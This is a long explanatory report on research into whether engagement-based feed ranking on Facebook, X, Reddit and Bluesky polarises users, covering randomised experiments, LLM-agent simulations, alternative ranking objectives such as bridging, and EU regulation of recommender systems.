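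The basic version contained a simple recommendation algorithm, although Larooij and Törnberg say that this happened without one. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they followed, and the other half favoured strangers' posts with many reposts. A second version, which showed strangers' posts in chronological order, is a better test. Attention became far more equal, and the most-followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. But segregation did not fall, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger.

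Larooij and Törnberg attribute the division to reposts, which build the network. People repost what they react to, their followers discover the original author, and some then follow that author. If people mostly repost and follow their own side, the network divides regardless of the order in which posts appear. Showing users more posts from the other party also made little difference, because they kept engaging with posts from their own.

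This is evidence for the echo-chamber explanation, in which people separate themselves. It is weaker evidence against filter bubbles, because neither version ranked strangers' posts by each user's tastes. Turning off the popularity ranking therefore doesn't show how much segregation a personalised ranking would add, and personalisation separated the two sides most in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations.

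It is also uncertain how closely language models imitate people when choosing whom to follow. A model playing a Republican may stick to its party more consistently than real Republicans do. The same patterns appeared with three language models, but all three could share that fault. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, gives some support to the method. In a simulation with 13,835 users played by language models, adding verified news to feeds raised engagement with news, in line with a comparable study of real people. However, that comparison tested how users react to posts, while Larooij and Törnberg's result depends mainly on whom users follow.

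## Whether ranked feeds change political attitudes

A feed can separate its users into groups without changing what anyone believes. Researchers ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023 and 2024 to test whether ranking changes attitudes, and the results seem to conflict. They detected no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. On X, one experiment found that the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right but did not change their feelings about the parties. Another found that hostile posts changed those feelings within days.

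### The 2020 experiments with Meta

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) agreed to work with outside academics on experiments with its users. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics, and that Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) adds that the academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the analysis, and that Meta could not block publication.

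Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some participants a chronological feed and left the others with the ranked one. This was one of three changes the team made to people's feeds from late September to late December. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Neither their issue polarisation nor their affective polarisation changed significantly.

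Some of these changes could have cancelled each other out. For example, less incivility might soften people's feelings about the other party, while more political content might harden them. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* also points out that, in the study's supplementary data, the chronological feed contained more political content from like-minded sources than the ranked one. Switching people to the chronological feed therefore did not test whether breaking up echo chambers changes attitudes.

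*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Facebook's data scientists had found that toxicity and misinformation were unusually common among reshares, so the experiment directly tested a suspected cause of polarisation. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to Scimex, a science news service. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their polarisation did not significantly change.

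Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber explanation on 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of the users, the researchers demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, including posts unrelated to politics.

| Share of what participants saw | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
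| Sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD. The eighth estimate, for votes and views of candidates, was 0.056 SD towards more partisan choices but was not statistically significant. The researchers also made 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong views, and none was significant.

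Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why reducing like-minded content did not measurably change users' political attitudes. Political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed, and people also get political information from television and friends. Opinions are hard to shift during a presidential campaign. The researchers chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it for ethical reasons, and they accept that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

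### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the ranked feed Guess and colleagues had used for comparison, and that Guess's paper did not report them.

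Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on views of news articles and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

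The measures probably don't explain the whole difference in untrustworthy content between the feeds. Even if they had applied throughout the study and cut such content by the full 24%, the ranked feed without them would still have contained about 22% less of it than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The measures' effect may also have been larger than 24% if election falsehoods were surging at the same time.

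The original researchers stood by their conclusions, Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking in use at the time, and that they had said in their paper that a different ranking might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, an academic and the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The journal *Science* ran an editorial to make the caveat more prominent, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

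The critics measured only what people saw, but the emergency measures could also have affected the results on attitudes. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. Some of them demoted posts that software classified as likely hate speech or incitement to violence. If they worked, the ranked feed was milder than usual, so switching it off removed less hostility than it would have in an ordinary month. Facebook withdrew several of the measures around the start of December, so those covered only part of the study.

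Wagner raised a separate concern about Meta's influence in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, saying that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. This may have shaped the public's first impression of the project, but it does not cast doubt on the measurements.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

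Everyone in the chronological-feed experiment had already been using a ranked feed, so the researchers could test only the effect of switching it off. This design would miss any lasting change that ranking caused when people first used it. X let users choose between the two feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching in both directions. Of their 4,965 participants, 24% had been using the chronological feed and 76% the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to switch feeds and compared them with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

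| Effect after about seven weeks (SD) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

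Switching people to the ranked feed had statistically significant effects on every measure in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effects. Of the people who moved to the ranked feed, 25% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The combined effect of 0.12 SD is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. It seems to come from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

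Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what each feed contained.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the ranking increased conservative posts by about 20% and liberal ones by only 3%. It promoted posts from activists on both sides by similar amounts and cut posts from news outlets by more than half.

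The accounts people followed may explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 12% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists, and there was no significant change in how many people followed liberal accounts. The accounts people follow also affect their chronological feed, which contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had tried the ranked feed than for those who had not. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably already followed the accounts it promotes, and will keep seeing their posts after switching it off.

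Other research supports the idea that the accounts people follow can change their opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment during the 2024 US election in which researchers gave young adults an incentive to follow five video creators. Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy.

The explanation is partly an inference. No participant in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment switched the ranking on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have tested this explanation directly. The data on followed accounts cover only about half of the participants. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average than other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they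 liked to control what they saw.

The shift towards conservative positions may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promoted engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative there. The same kind of ranking might favour the left elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform owner's preferences can also matter.

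### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways, but an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the changes began, about one in ten posts in participants' feeds met this standard.

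The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
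| Anger while scrolling (0–100 scale) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

Both confidence intervals for the final survey come close to zero, so neither result would be very persuasive alone. They are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions in two separate groups. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger were no longer detectable in the survey after the study, which suggests they faded quickly.

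The participants were not typical users. All were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. They took part in the summer of 2024, during a presidential campaign. Daniel Gayo Avello, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, adds that people willing to install a browser plug-in may be unusual. The final survey took place the day after the study, so nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

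The experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings, but this is only part of the case against engagement-based ranking. All participants used X's ranked feed, so the experiment could not compare that feed with a chronological one. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with milder ones. On this evidence, a ranking could amplify hostility just by favouring political posts.

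### How the results fit together

The Facebook and X results probably differ partly because the experiments changed the number of hostile posts people saw by very different amounts. In Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, participants with the altered feed saw about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of roughly 260 posts. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' X experiment saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile, so a 91% cut removed about 15. If feelings change in proportion to the number of hostile posts, removing 1.2 a day would warm them by less than 0.2 degrees.

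Even the large Facebook sample could not have detected a change this small. The 29-point rise in the American thermometer gap since 1978 equals 1.08 SD, so one SD is about 27 points. The smallest change that Nyhan and colleagues could detect, 0.019 SD, is about half a degree on the thermometer. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined hostility differently, but it shows that their results need not conflict.

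Gauthier and colleagues' experiment found no change in feelings from X's own ranking, possibly because the effect was too small to detect. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the share of political tweets that attacked the other side was eight percentage points higher in the ranked feed. For someone who reads 50 political posts a day, that is four extra attacks, enough to cool their feelings by about half a degree at the rate implied by Piccardi and colleagues' results. Only about 1,200 of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had started on the chronological feed, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect this small.

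Partisanship is also harder to change than opinions on current events. Many people have supported or disliked a party for decades, but they may still be making up their minds about a new war or a criminal investigation. This could explain why X's ranking changed opinions on current events without affecting partisanship. It does not explain why switching the ranking off had no effect on those same opinions. That result is better evidence that first exposure to the ranking has a lasting effect.

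If lasting effects also explain the null results on Facebook, recent users might have responded more to a change in their feed, because they had less past exposure to outweigh it. Nyhan and colleagues found no such pattern, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because even recent users may have been on Facebook long enough to form habits.

The length of the experiments does not explain the results in any simple way. The Facebook experiments ran longer than the week-long experiments that changed hostile posts, but found smaller effects. A short experiment may pick up a reaction that later fades. A longer one gives opinions more time to change but also gives people time to adapt. Trials lasting more than a week on other feeds include the eight-week Bluesky experiment and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested alternative rankings with 9,386 users over six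 months.

Platforms also differ and change over time. Before the intervention, 32% of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw were about politics or social issues, far more than on Facebook in 2020. Facebook later reduced the visibility of news, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* documents, and X has rebuilt its ranking since 2023. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen warn that such changes may invalidate earlier findings. They see browser extensions as a possible solution, because researchers can use them to run new tests without a platform's permission.

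### What a two-degree change means

The gap between Americans' thermometer ratings of the two parties grew by about 0.7 points a year between 1978 and 2020. Piccardi and colleagues use that rate to compare their effects of 2.11 and 2.48 points to about 3 and 3.6 years of change. The comparison is a useful guide to size, but it does not mean that a week with fewer hostile posts undid three years of polarisation. The national trend has lasted for decades, while the researchers measured their effect after one day. They also measured only feelings about the opposing party, not the gap between the two ratings.

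This effect must level off or partly fade over time. If hostile posts cooled feelings by another 2.48 degrees every week, the total after a year would be 129 degrees, more than the whole thermometer. The effect might still persist at about two degrees, or about 7% of the rise in polarisation since 1978, for as long as a platform kept the same ranking.

A small average can hide larger effects on some people. Feelings could cool by an average of two degrees because everyone's cooled by two degrees, which few would notice, or because one person in 20 cooled by 40 degrees and stopped speaking to a neighbour, while the rest didn't change. Piccardi and colleagues and Nyhan and colleagues both compared subgroups and found no significant differences, but the people most affected may not be concentrated in any one of the groups they compared.

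Small shifts in opinion could also matter because so many people use these platforms. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, puts X's audience at about 54 million American adults. If ranking changed the minds of 1% of them on some issue, it would affect about 540,000 people. Such a shift would not necessarily change an election, since people can change their view of Ukraine without changing their vote, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship.

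Even a large experiment may not rule out an effect that would matter politically. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) discusses another part of the Meta project, in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. The estimated shift in votes was 2.6%, which could decide a close race, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The result is consistent with both an important effect and no effect.

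### What randomising individuals cannot detect

Bak-Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues develop Narayanan's point that experiments on individuals can miss harms to a whole society. They compare this to testing whether high electricity demand causes blackouts. If researchers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid goes down, including the control group. In both cases, the treated and control substations end up the same, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that demand does not matter.

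Social media users are similarly connected, since a person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through ranked feeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that ranking makes people's feelings about the other party half a degree colder directly and another two degrees colder by making their friends angrier. An experiment on a few thousand strangers would detect only the half-degree effect, because people in both groups would have equally angry friends.

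Experiments that take a feed away can also miss effects that built up before the experiment began. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. If long-time users gave it up for a week, they would still speak the language, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone whom a feed polarised over several years may remain polarised after three months without it.

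Researchers would have to assign whole networks of friends to the same feed to measure effects that pass between people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done so. They recommend combining experiments with models and studies of events that resemble experiments, such as the arrival of the internet or social media in some places before others. Studies of such events fairly consistently link social media to more polarisation, more hate crime and less trust, but they mostly test access to social media, so they cannot separate the effects of ranking from the effects of everything else people do there. They also rely on the assumption that political trends were not already different in the places that got access earlier.

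These arguments explain how ranking could polarise a society without experiments detecting it, but they are not evidence that it does. They also apply to the experiments that found effects. Gauthier and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues also randomised individuals, so their results cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. The total effect could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

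### Evidence from outside the United States

The experiments with Meta and the two on X all used American participants. The United States is an unusual test case because it has two dominant parties and a particularly steep rise in affective polarisation. In a country with many parties, users may have no single opposing side for posts in their feed to insult. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the idea that X also moves people to the right in other countries is only a hypothesis.

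Outside the United States, the closest evidence on a change in ranking is probably the comparison of Italians' views before and after Facebook's 2018 change, but that was not an experiment. Researchers have also run randomised trials abroad in which people leave Facebook altogether, but these test the whole platform instead of its ranking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that two trials of this kind produced opposite results. In the United States, people who left Facebook for a month became less polarised. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left for a week became more hostile to other ethnic groups, and some of them may have had little contact with those groups except on Facebook.

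## What happens when the ranking objective is changed

If ranking by engagement fills feeds with hostile posts, a feed ranked for something else should contain fewer of them. If those posts also make people dislike their opponents, that dislike should lessen too. Chronological feeds are a crude test of this, because they also remove everything else the ranking does. Around the 2024 US election, two research teams built rankings with different objectives and tested them with real users.

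### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* began as a competition in which researchers proposed rankings that might reduce conflict between groups. A panel of academics judged the entries on scientific interest and practicality, and three went into the experiment. The organisers added two rankings that use text-scoring software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped to fund the study.

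| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals side with typically conservative views, or the reverse | Lower, but not significant |
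| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, but not significant |
| Add News | Added news on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Whenever a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X, a browser extension sent the top posts to a server, which applied the assigned ranking and returned the new feed. The control group's posts went through the same server but kept the platform's own ranking. Everyone waited the same half-second, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. Participants had at least two weeks of unaltered feeds before the new rankings started. The experiment ran for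 six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and the final sample was 9,386 people.

Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the five rankings. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which the researchers equate to about two and a half years of the US trend in affective polarisation. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Their general trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

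They compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down people's feeds on X. But Piccardi's figure covers only feelings about the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes the cooling towards people's own party, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

A result this small could also be luck. The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test (1 − 0.95¹⁰). All five rankings appeared to reduce polarisation, but this is only partly reassuring, because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. If that group happened to be unusually hostile, every ranking would appear to reduce polarisation.

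The results for individual rankings only partly support the idea that hostile posts cause the harm. Promoting constructive posts had a significant effect only when the ranking also demoted toxic ones, but the difference between those two versions was not significant. Add News worked about as well as demoting toxicity, although it was not designed to remove hostile posts. The added news may still have pushed some of them further down the feed. It does not appear to have worked by informing people, since participants' knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

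### What the new rankings cost

Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but about 19 more on X. If X's ranking had already kept people on the site for as long as possible, any change should have reduced the time they spent there. The researchers conclude that a platform can sometimes become better for society without losing business.

This conclusion may be too hopeful. The extension measured time only on computers, so it would have missed any change in phone use. Time is also only part of what a platform sells. In the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts, the number of adverts Facebook users saw fell far more than the time they spent there. Diverse Approval was an exception to the pattern, as it reduced time on X and had no clear effect on the other two platforms.

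Users also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD on an index of questions about the previous two weeks. Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) accounted for most of this. The researchers suggest that bad news upsets people, that posts contradicting their assumptions are unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones is the most promising of the five, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experiences.

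### How far the results reach

The extension could alter feeds only on computers, and most people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the experiment probably understates the effects the rankings could have. The sample also leaned left, with 62% of participants identifying as Democrats or leaning towards them.

About 45% of the 17,095 people who installed the extension were not in the final sample, mostly because they removed it within a week. The new rankings cannot have driven those people away, since everyone still had an unaltered feed at that point. Later dropout is more of a concern, because only 3,739 people, or 40% of the final sample, answered the last survey in January, three to four months after the new rankings began. The researchers found no sign that people left some groups more than others, but those who stayed may have been the ones who minded the changes least.

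None of the five rankings fully replaced engagement as the objective. The extension started with posts that the platforms had already ranked highly, and politicians and publishers kept writing for the platforms' own rankings. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people's friends would become less hostile and creators would have a reason to change what they post. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it changed the feeds of only scattered individuals.

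Other ways of reducing partisan dislike have larger effects at first. A review cited in the study found an average change of 5.4 points on the thermometer. But most of the methods it covered were one-off exercises that would be hard to repeat for millions of people, whereas a platform could run a new ranking indefinitely.

### Reducing the reach of extreme accounts

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. This gave them full control over the ranking, which researchers on X and Facebook do not have. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and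 the third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of users who post often and hold extreme views.

The engagement feed showed more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, especially after the election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, the engagement feed would have raised it to almost two in five. The researchers filtered out spam and hate speech before ranking posts, so their engagement feed may have been milder than a commercial one.

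People shown the engagement feed thought the users around them disliked the other party more. This is a change in perceived animosity, not affective polarisation. A Democrat might like Republicans as much as before and still come to believe that other Democrats loathe them. Such beliefs could still matter if people copy what they take to be normal.

The engagement feed also made people worse at judging what others found acceptable. According to Kellogg Insight, people thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. The researchers had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that others approved of them. William Brady, who led the study, suggests that toxic posts often draw angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. A quotation from Brady in Northwestern University's account implies the opposite error, that people thought toxic posts were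 more acceptable than they were. Kellogg Insight's version seems more likely, since Northwestern also calls the result unexpected.

The engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone engaged with toxic posts under any of the feeds, which suggests that a small number of people both write such posts and react to them. A ranking trained on those reactions can then show the posts to everyone else.

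The study was not a good test of whether a calmer feed drives people away, because bored participants could not simply leave as they could on an ordinary platform. Their instructions required them to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

The feed that limited extreme accounts contained fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as evidence that platforms may be able to offer calmer feeds and still satisfy users. But enjoyment was an exploratory outcome, so this finding needs replication.

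It is also unclear why the feed was calmer. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to the study's supplementary material, the system labelled posts for both qualities, so it could have done this. If the feed demoted toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity is much less surprising, and the result cannot show how much a platform would reduce toxicity just by limiting the influence of extreme users.

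### How bridging-based ranking works

Engagement-based ranking can reward a post that one side loves and the other can't stand. Bridging-based ranking gives that post little credit, because it looks for approval from both sides. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and predicts what share of each group would value three posts. (The figures are invented.)

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower of the two |
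|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Republicans are wrecking our schools" | 40% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| A costed plan to raise teachers' pay | 18% | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| A photo of a cat | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Ranking by average approval puts the attack on Republicans above the plan. Ranking by the lower of the two figures puts the plan well ahead, with 14% against 2%. A platform could instead multiply the two figures, so that strong support on one side makes up for some weakness on the other. The plan would still rank higher, with a score of 0.025 against 0.008.

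Community Notes uses a similar principle to decide which corrections to display, but with real ratings from people who usually disagree. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Diverse Approval used a language model to predict what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value. This is quicker than collecting ratings, but a prediction about the average can miss disagreements within a party. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names scored the wording of a post, without predicting who would approve of it.

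Software can also misclassify wording. The researchers planned to reward nuance but dropped that measure because it mostly picked out long comments. They also stopped penalising profanity because the software flagged too many constructive posts.

One problem with bridging is that it favours posts nobody objects to, such as the cat photo. A feed full of such posts would be pleasant but would tell people little about politics. Diverse Approval avoided this by replacing political posts only with other political posts. Even so, a post saying that everyone should vote would probably rank above any proposal about schools.

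Bridging can also hide what minorities need to say. Suppose 3% of users belong to a religious minority, spread evenly across both parties. A post about discrimination against them appeals to 60% of that minority and 5% of everyone else. Its approval in each party is about 7% (0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 5%), half that of the plan for teachers' pay. A personalised engagement ranking would at least show the post to the people it concerns. A bridging score that is the same for everyone would push it down even in their feeds. An accurate report of a politician's corruption could also be pushed down if that politician's supporters don't want to read it.

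The result also depends on how the platform groups its users. Suppose 35% of rural users and 5% of urban users approve of a post about farm subsidies, whatever their party, and half of each party's supporters live in rural areas. The post counts as bridging if the platform groups users by party, because 20% of each group approve, but as divisive if it groups them into rural and urban, because only 5% of urban users approve. In a country with six parties, a rule that uses the lowest approval figure would let any one party's supporters veto a post.

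These problems are less serious if a platform uses bridging as one part of a score. The Challenge's stated aim is to make conflict constructive, not to enforce consensus. But the evidence for bridging is still thin. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five rankings to the method in the example, did not significantly reduce polarisation on its own. In Brady's earlier simulated network, a bridging-based feed also led people to underestimate how common some moral and emotional posts were.

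### X's boost for replies to friends

X tried a simpler change in July 2026, when it began to favour posts from mutuals (people who follow each other). Hutchinson (2026) remarked in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that such a change should not have been necessary. According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, credited this change, which he called a "15x boost" to the reply predictor, with cutting ragebait about tenfold.

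According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach*, X's published code adds 15 to a reply's usual weight of 5 rather than multiplying it by 15. The total is 20, four times the usual weight, whereas multiplying would give 75. The boost applies only to original posts, not to replies or reposts. Mick found that the weight was still 20 in early December. Bier may have been describing the added 15 loosely, or X may have changed the rule between July and August.

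The difference matters for the calm post and the provocation from the earlier example. The calm post had a 10% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a repost. With August's weights, the scores are:

| Post | No boost | Add 15 to the reply weight | Multiply the reply weight by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post by a friend | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.435 |
| Provocation by a friend | 0.178 | 0.778 | 2.978 |
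| Provocation by a stranger | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Provocation by someone the user follows, but who does not follow back | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

Adding 15 to the weight raises the score of the friend's calm post from 0.085 to 0.160, which ranks it above a stranger's provocative post but not above one from a politician or commentator the user follows. If X had multiplied the weight by 15 instead, the calm post would rank above both.

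The added 15 helps the provocative friend most, giving their post eight times as many extra points as the calm post because the user is eight times as likely to reply to it. The change would therefore reduce ragebait only if friends rarely post it. That may well be true, since people tend to follow each other when they get on, and many of their replies will be friendly. But if a user's friends enjoy political fights, the boost could put more angry posts in the feed.

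The tenfold cut is X's own claim. Bier did not say how the company defined or counted ragebait, and other rules may have contributed to any fall. Mick reports, for example, that once X labels a post as insulting people, the post no longer appears in the main feeds of users who do not follow its author. To check the claim, outsiders would need to apply one definition of ragebait to copies of the same users' feeds from before and after July.

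### Letting users choose

A platform can also keep its ranking and let users turn it off. On X, the ranked For You feed is the default, and users have to switch manually to a feed that shows only accounts they follow, as Leibniz-HBI explains. Bluesky users instead start with a chronological feed and can subscribe to thousands of other feeds.

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The alternative need not be the default or chronological. A platform could comply by showing everyone the most shared posts of the day, which would still reward engagement. In Germano and colleagues' simulations, a ranking of that kind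 promoted extreme articles even though every reader saw the same order.

How easily people can find and keep a feed that isn't based on profiling also matters. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users to the profiled feed after they closed the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, including giving researchers access to data. In January 2026 the Commission widened an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommendation systems. That investigation could matter more for polarisation than the Dutch ruling, because it concerns the feed most people use and not just the alternative.

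Switching off a ranking may not undo its effects. When researchers switched off X's ranking for people who had been using it, those users' opinions did not measurably change, possibly because they kept following accounts the ranking had led them to. Platforms could also give users finer controls than an on-off switch. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the weight Twitter gave to "not interested" because it lets people train the feed to show less of what they don't want, but he thought more explicit controls would be far better. Ziv Epstein, who studied the values X amplifies, warned in 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could create new echo chambers. Re-ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted had a similar drawback, since it mostly removed attacks on the readers' own side.

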